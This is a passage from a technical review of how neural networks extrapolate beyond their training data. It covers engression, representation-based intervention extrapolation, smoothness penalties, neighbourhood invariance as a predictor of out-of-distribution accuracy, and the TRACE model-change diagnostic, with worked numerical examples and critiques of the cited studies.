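Other methods rely on knowledge of how the data arise. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that, if networks extrapolate linear functions well, it helps to build the nonlinear part of the task into the architecture. On a road map, for example, the shortest distance to a town can be found by adding each neighbouring town's shortest distance to the length of the road connecting the two, then taking the smallest sum. If the architecture takes the minimum, the network only has to learn the sum, which is linear. Xu and colleagues found that networks designed this way could handle larger graphs and unfamiliar road lengths. Choosing the right nonlinearity requires knowledge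 of the task or an extensive search. A tanh network extrapolated a tanh function well if the training range was wide enough, but it did not extrapolate other functions well.

*Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) presents a regression method of the same name that uses noise to extrapolate beyond the training data. The usual model, y = g(x) + η, adds the noise η to the output of g. Shen and Meinshausen instead consider y = g(x + η), which adds the noise to the input before applying g. An example at the edge of the training range then sometimes gives the value of g at a point outside that range.

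Suppose the output is g(x + η), where g(x) = x² for positive x and the noise η is spread evenly between −1 and 1. Training inputs go up to 2. At x = 2, the median output is g(2) = 4. The noise exceeds 0.8 in a tenth of cases, so the 90th percentile is g(2.8) = 7.84. This is also the median output at x = 2.8, which is outside the training range. A method that fits only the average output at each x discards this information. Engression fits the whole distribution of outputs by comparing random samples from the model with the observed values.

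Engression works only if g always increases or always decreases, so that percentiles of the noise correspond to percentiles of the output. g doesn't need a Lipschitz limit, and more noise helps because it carries inputs further beyond the training range. Training with noisy inputs, a common way to smooth a network, relies on the opposite assumption, that noise added to x has no effect on the output, so it keeps y fixed. If the noise in the data enters after g, engression gains nothing from it, and in the quadratic models that Shen and Meinshausen analysed, it falls back to a linear fit.

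Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, apply a similar idea to learned representations. They want to predict the effect of an action A, such as a dose, at a level that nobody has tried. The action changes a hidden state Z, which determines both the observed data X and, with some noise U, the outcome Y:

Z = M·A + V, X = g₀(Z), Y = ℓ(Z) + U.

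V is the variation between individuals, which may be related to U. The method has four steps:

1. Train an encoder φ to represent X, with the constraint that the average of φ(X) depends linearly on A.
2. Regress φ(X) on A. The residuals estimate V.
3. Regress Y on both φ(X) and the residuals, to separate the effect of the state from that of related noise.
4. For a new action a, add the residuals to the predicted state and average the predicted outcomes.

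Suppose the training doses lie between 0 and 1, a person's state Z is the dose plus V, V is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the average outcome in state z is ℓ(z) = z². At a dose of 3, the average outcome is 3² + 1 = 10. No one received that dose, but a person with a dose of 1 and V = 2 was in the state Z = 3. So extrapolating to an unseen dose becomes interpolating among observed states. With limited data, the model still can't extrapolate far beyond the training doses, because only about one person in 740 has a V above 3.

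The approach assumes that the action A has a linear effect on the state Z, V can take any value, and different states always give different data. Under these conditions, recovering Z up to rescaling, mixing and shifting its coordinates is enough for extrapolation. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that regressing Y on A alone is not enough, and their experiments with synthetic data support the method.

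A penalty on the Jacobian of φ could interfere with this extrapolation. For example, tanh(Z) flattens out for large values, and its slope is smaller than that of Z everywhere except at zero. An encoder that returns tanh(Z) therefore gets a lower penalty than one that returns Z. But its average output no longer depends linearly on the dose, so the linearity constraint rules it out. With this encoder, extending a straight line to higher doses gives the wrong state.

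### Testing the penalty itself

In their main experiments, Kang and colleagues and Adcock and colleagues vary the shift, the task or the amount of data, but not the strength of a smoothness penalty. Their results show how networks extrapolate, but the effect of a penalty is still an inference from the arguments above.

The circuit and piston functions would suit a direct test because their true values are known everywhere. One could train the same network with several penalty strengths and measure the error separately inside and outside the training box. The strength should be chosen using held-out data from inside the box, as in source validation. Repeating the test at different noise levels would show whether any gain comes from better extrapolation or from the ordinary protection against noise seen in the 12-point example.

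Robotics is a harder setting. In *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations*, Dittadi (2023) studied how pre-trained representations affect robotic tasks under distribution shift, including the move from simulation to the real world. The thesis focuses on whether representations capture the structure of a scene, for example by encoding its factors of variation separately. To test smoothness in this setting, researchers would need to compare representations that capture this structure equally well but differ in how sharply they change as the image changes. Otherwise, a difference in success could be due to structure rather than smoothness.

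## Is smoothness itself what helps, and can the benefit be predicted?

A network trained with a smoothness penalty may do better on shifted data for reasons that have little to do with smoothness. The penalty also changes in-distribution accuracy, how closely the network can fit its training labels, and the path the weights take during training. Adversarial training and added noise also change the training data. A comparison with standard training measures all these effects together. That is enough to decide whether to use one method on one dataset, but it gives little basis for predicting the result on another dataset.

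### Separating the causes

Each side effect needs its own comparison:

| What else the method changes | Comparison that helps to separate it |
|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy | Standard networks with the same in-distribution accuracy |
| Capacity to fit the training data | A network limited in another way, such as fewer units, until its training loss matches |
| Optimisation | Standard training with its own search over learning rate, momentum and training time |
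| Training data | Random perturbations of the same length, or clean data for the same number of updates |

These comparisons are imperfect because the controls can change smoothness too. Rosca and colleagues count early stopping, data augmentation and penalties on large weights as smoothing methods. A study should therefore measure the smoothness of each trained network's composed function, h(φ(x)), at the shifted inputs. If smoothness causes the benefit, networks that are equally smooth and equally accurate in-distribution should have similar OOD accuracy, whichever method produced them.

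Optimisation is the easiest of these effects to overlook. Rosca and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on handwritten digits, with different learning rates and no smoothness penalty. They reached the same test accuracy, but their smoothness differed throughout training. Adding the same penalty to both would constrain one much more than the other, so an experiment with only one learning rate may be testing how well the penalty suits that rate.

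Spectral normalisation divides a weight matrix W by its largest singular value σ, which also changes the size of the training steps. The gradient for W is 1/σ times the gradient for the normalised matrix W/σ, and a step in W moves W/σ by only 1/σ of the step's length. Apart from a correction that keeps the norm fixed, W/σ therefore moves as if the learning rate were σ² times smaller, or 25 times smaller when σ = 5.

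The effect of smoothing can also depend on momentum, a training setting that controls how much of each weight update carries into the next. In generative adversarial networks, one network produces images and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. When Rosca and colleagues applied spectral normalisation to the second network, training became less sensitive to the learning rate if momentum was low. With high momentum, training converged more slowly and was harder to tune.

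Rosca found a clearer case in reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error. Smoothness regularisation improved performance, but changes to the optimiser alone could recover the gain. The result doesn't concern distribution shift, but the same test would work there. If a different step size gives the same gain in OOD accuracy without any smoothness term, the gain is not evidence that smoothness itself helps. Her thesis also shows that the optimiser can affect smoothness, because the finite steps of gradient descent can act as a smoothness penalty.

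Capacity and data scaling are easier to control. On the two crescents, a Lipschitz cap of 10 gave a much better fit than the cap of 1. The scale of the inputs affects penalties as well as caps. Multiplying the inputs by 10 divides a squared-gradient penalty by 100 for the same predictions, so its weight must be 100 times larger to have the same effect. It therefore makes sense to reuse a paper's penalty weight only on inputs of the same scale.

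### Smoothness along plausible variations

Another approach is to train many networks and check whether the smoother ones do better on shifted data. Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, proposed a measure for this that needs no labels. Ng, Hulkund and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Neighborhood Invariance*, renamed the measure and extended the study from 3,222 networks to 4,644. For each test input, the procedure is:

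1. Make ten altered versions, using transformations that should preserve the label.
2. Classify the original and the ten altered versions.
3. Record the share that falls into the most common class.

If a network classifies eight of the 11 versions of an input as a dog, two as a cat and one as a horse, its *neighbourhood invariance* at that input is 8/11, or 0.73. The network's score is the average of this value over the test set.

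The experiments covered photographs, handwritten and photographed digits, product reviews and sentence pairs, with over 100 combinations of training and test domain. The table gives Kendall's τ, which is 1 if ranking the networks by invariance gives the same order as ranking them by OOD accuracy, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A τ of 0.724 means that, without ties, 86% of network pairs are in the right order. The image results use random combinations of common image alterations, and the text results use a language model that replaces some of the words. The last column gives results for the better of two methods that predict accuracy from the network's confidence.

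| Test data | Invariance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted ImageNet sets | 0.724 | 0.703 |
| ImageNet-A (hard photographs) | 0.586 | 0.248 |
| CIFAR-10 and similar sets | 0.768 | 0.548 |
| Digits | 0.642 | 0.682 |
| Reviews, small network | 0.677 | 0.517 |
| Reviews, RoBERTa | 0.832 | 0.722 |
| Entailment, small network | 0.570 | 0.568 |
| Entailment, RoBERTa | 0.750 | 0.581 |

The spectral and Frobenius norms of the weights did far worse. Ng and colleagues found correlations that were close to zero or negative, but did not report the individual values. Weight norms are at a disadvantage because they are the same for every test set, and because rescaling the layers can change them without changing any predictions. The size of the network's gradient at the same test inputs would have been a stronger competitor, but the study considered only measures that don't require gradients. It therefore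 rules out weight norms as a guide, but not local smoothness in every direction.

The two kinds of smoothness are nevertheless different properties, as an image with only two pixels, a and b, shows. Take the functions

f(a, b) = 100(a − b) and g(a, b) = (a + b)/2.

The Lipschitz constant of f is about 141 and that of g is about 0.71, so g is far smoother by the usual measure. But brightening both pixels by 0.5 leaves f unchanged and raises g by 0.5. If such changes in brightness are the only shift, f is more stable. A global Lipschitz penalty would still favour g, because it also takes into account changes that never happen.

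The choice of transformations matters for the same reason. On the digit datasets, τ was 0.667 when the altered versions were shifted sideways or vertically, but −0.316 when they were flipped and cropped. A mirrored 3 is no longer a 3, so classifying it the same way as the original doesn't indicate a good classifier. Choosing the transformations adds knowledge about the task that a Jacobian penalty doesn't use.

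### Correlation among trained networks

These correlations don't establish that making a network more invariant will make it more accurate. To get a wide enough range of accuracies, Ng and colleagues trained many of the text networks with some labels replaced at random, which they note makes a network less smooth. Wrong labels also lower accuracy directly, so they could produce a correlation even if smoothness had no effect on accuracy. They can't explain the whole pattern, because the small networks for reviews were trained without random labels and still reached a correlation of 0.677.

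On ImageNet, invariance was less informative for networks that someone had tried to make robust. The correlation was 0.763 among networks with standard training but 0.650 among those trained with augmentation or a robustness method.

The measure also fails far from the training data, because a network that gives every input the same answer has a perfect invariance of 1. Ng and colleagues trained 200 small networks on points near one pole of a 16-dimensional sphere and tested them at increasing distances. The correlation started high, reached about zero an eighth of the way around the sphere, and then became negative.

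Real text shifts were less extreme. For RoBERTa networks trained on ordinary product reviews, τ was still 0.816 on reviews of medicines. For sentence pairs from clinical notes, the best τ was 0.540 for RoBERTa and 0.247 for the small networks. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes neighbourhood invariance as robust in OOD settings where other methods fail, but this overstates the result for the small networks on clinical notes.

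A measure that ranks networks well may still predict their accuracy poorly. When Ng and colleagues fitted a straight line to predict accuracy from invariance, the average error was about 1 to 2 percentage points for the text networks, but 12 for the shifted ImageNet sets and 31 for ImageNet-A.

### What source data can reveal about the right strength

Accuracy on new data generally rises and then falls as the perturbation radius or the penalty grows, and where it peaks depends on the shift. Held-out source data can show when smoothing is so strong that the network no longer fits its task, but they are much less useful for choosing among the remaining settings.

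Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, show that the setting with the best in-distribution accuracy can have worse out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy than other settings. Using Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, they froze the representation φ of each of ten pre-trained networks and trained new linear heads on it from ten random starting points for 1 to 10 passes through the data. For nearly every φ, the heads with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. All the heads on one φ share its Jacobian, so measuring the representation's smoothness could not have distinguished them.

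To cover a wider range, Teney and colleagues also trained groups of heads with a term that pushes their gradients in different directions. OOD accuracy then rose with in-distribution accuracy up to a point and fell beyond it. This trade-off was not visible when they plotted only the ordinary heads trained for ten passes, with all ten representations together. Those heads had nearly equal in-distribution accuracy but widely varying OOD accuracy.

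They compared methods including mixup on five other datasets and found inverse relations, to varying degrees, in four. On Waterbirds, source validation was a poor guide to which method to use and when to stop training. These experiments show that source accuracy can be misleading, but none of them varies the strength of a smoothness penalty, so they don't show that a stronger penalty than the one source validation recommends would do better.

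Testing on an artificial shift helps, but testing at one level of severity isn't enough. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) added ten levels of noise to handwritten digits and trained networks on clean and very slightly noisy images. For each method, they picked the three networks that did best when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.32, then tested them with more noise. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with mixup as an example of a smoothing method.

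| Network and training | Noise 0.32 | Noise 0.40 | Noise 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, standard | 77.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 |
| Small network, mixup | 93.2 | 84.1 | 69.2 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 97.4 | 84.0 | 54.8 |
| ResNet-50, mixup | 85.4 | 49.2 | 26.6 |

At the first noise level, the standard ResNet-50 beats the small network with mixup by 4 points. They tie at the second, and the small network leads by 14 points at the third, although the ResNet-50's accuracy there varies a lot between runs. At every noise level, mixup helps the small network and hurts the ResNet-50, so a result for one architecture doesn't carry over to another.

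Training on the most severe shift doesn't always make a model robust to milder ones. Training on very noisy digits along with clean ones did make the networks robust to milder noise. But with rotated digits, training on strong rotations could lower accuracy on slight ones. When Li and colleagues darkened CIFAR-10 images and added the grain typical of low light, training on the darkest images lowered accuracy even on the clean ones.

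Models with similar accuracy on clean data can also differ greatly under noise. A linear head on CLIP's representation classified clean digits about as well as a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, but fell more than 40 points behind at the lowest noise level. The researchers suspect that this kind of noise was very rare in CLIP's training data.

Without target labels, a reasonable way to choose the smoothing strength is to discard values that reduce source accuracy too much and compare the rest on several kinds of artificial shift, each at several severities. These shifts should not be the ones used in training. If several source domains are available, holding out each in turn adds some real shifts to the comparison. Neighbourhood invariance on unlabelled target inputs can be a further check, but it should not be maximised, because a penalty strong enough to make the network's output constant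 would give the highest score.

A small labelled sample from the target, if available, is more useful than any of these. Suppose two networks are about equally accurate, and on 10% of the inputs one is right and the other is wrong. With 200 labelled inputs, the measured difference in accuracy has a standard error of about √(0.10/200), or 2.2 points. This is small enough to detect a gain of 10 points, but not the 1 or 2 points that many smoothing methods achieve. With 2,000 inputs, the standard error falls to 0.7 points.

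### The TRACE diagnostic

Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, combine gradient norms with distances between representations to estimate how much a change of model can alter the risk. Suppose a hospital replaces a model trained on scans from its old scanners with one trained on scans from new ones. TRACE asks how much the average loss on the *old* scans could change. This is a different problem from predicting accuracy on the new scans. The bound on the size of the change is a sum of four terms, plus allowances for finite samples:

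- the *generalisation gap* of the old model, estimated as the difference between its training loss and its loss on held-out data from its own domain;
- the same gap for the new model;
- the *model change*, which is the average distance between the two models' class scores on the new scans, multiplied by at most √2 for cross-entropy loss;
- the *shift penalty*, (G₁ + G₂) × c × W.

G₁ and G₂ measure how sensitive each model's loss is to its input. Each is a high percentile, such as the 99th, of the gradient norms on held-out examples. W is the Wasserstein distance between old and new scans, computed on representations from a fixed network, and c converts W into a distance between inputs.

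If the two gaps add up to 0.05, the scores differ by 0.1 on average, G₁ = 0.5, G₂ = 0.3, c = 1 and W = 0.2, then the terms sum to 0.05 + 0.14 + 0.16 = 0.35. Halving both gradients lowers the total to 0.27, provided that smoothing does not change the other terms.

The formula is a guarantee only if each G is at least as large as the Lipschitz constant of that model's loss, which is the steepest gradient anywhere. G is a percentile of the gradients in a sample, so it can't exceed that constant, and the condition holds only if the two are equal. The feature distance also undermines the guarantee, because ResNet-50, which supplied the features in the image tests, reduces the 150,528 numbers of a standard-sized image to 2,048. Some different images must then have the same features, and no c can convert a distance of zero into the true one. In practice, TRACE is therefore a score for ranking models,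 and its usefulness depends on how well it ranks them.

In the main test, Anjidani and colleagues started from a network trained on photographs and fine-tuned 20 candidate replacements on sketches. A simplified score, based on model change and shift, had a rank correlation of 0.944 with the increase in loss on photographs. At one chosen threshold for harm, it separated harmful from harmless replacements perfectly. Each network's average confidence did almost as well, with a correlation of −0.874 and a separation score of 0.98 out of 1. With only 20 candidates, chance could account for the difference between the two measures. If all the candidates used the same sketches, the feature distance W was the same for all of them, so the test provides little evidence about how useful W is.

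A second experiment compared two ways of choosing which paintings to label for fine-tuning. One minimised the Wasserstein distance and the other a different measure of mismatch. With 250 labelled paintings, the second method changed the model more (66.6 against 44.7), which the paper takes as a sign of harmful instability. But its change in loss on photographs was smaller (4.48 against 5.11), so ranking the two methods by the model-change term gives the wrong order.

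The paper's theoretical example also gives weaker support than the paper claims. The example fits a line through the origin by ridge regression and moves the average input by μ. The paper states that both the bound and the true change in risk grow in proportion to μ. With one input of variance 1, a true slope of 2 and a penalty equal to the squared slope, moving the inputs by 0.1 changes the source risk by −0.010, and moving them by 0.2 changes it by −0.039. Doubling the shift therefore roughly quadruples the change in risk but only about doubles the shift penalty. The risk also falls, which a bound on the absolute size of the change can't show.

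One could choose a smoothing strength by adding the shift penalty from the basic Wasserstein bound, G × c × W, to each network's source loss and picking the network with the lower total. Suppose a lightly smoothed network has a source loss of 0.2 and G = 1, a strongly smoothed one has a source loss of 0.3 and G = 0.5, and W = 0.1. With the default c = 1, the totals are 0.30 and 0.35, which favours light smoothing. With c = 4, they are 0.60 and 0.50, which favours strong smoothing. Finding the right c would require knowing how much the loss rises under the shift, which takes labelled target data.
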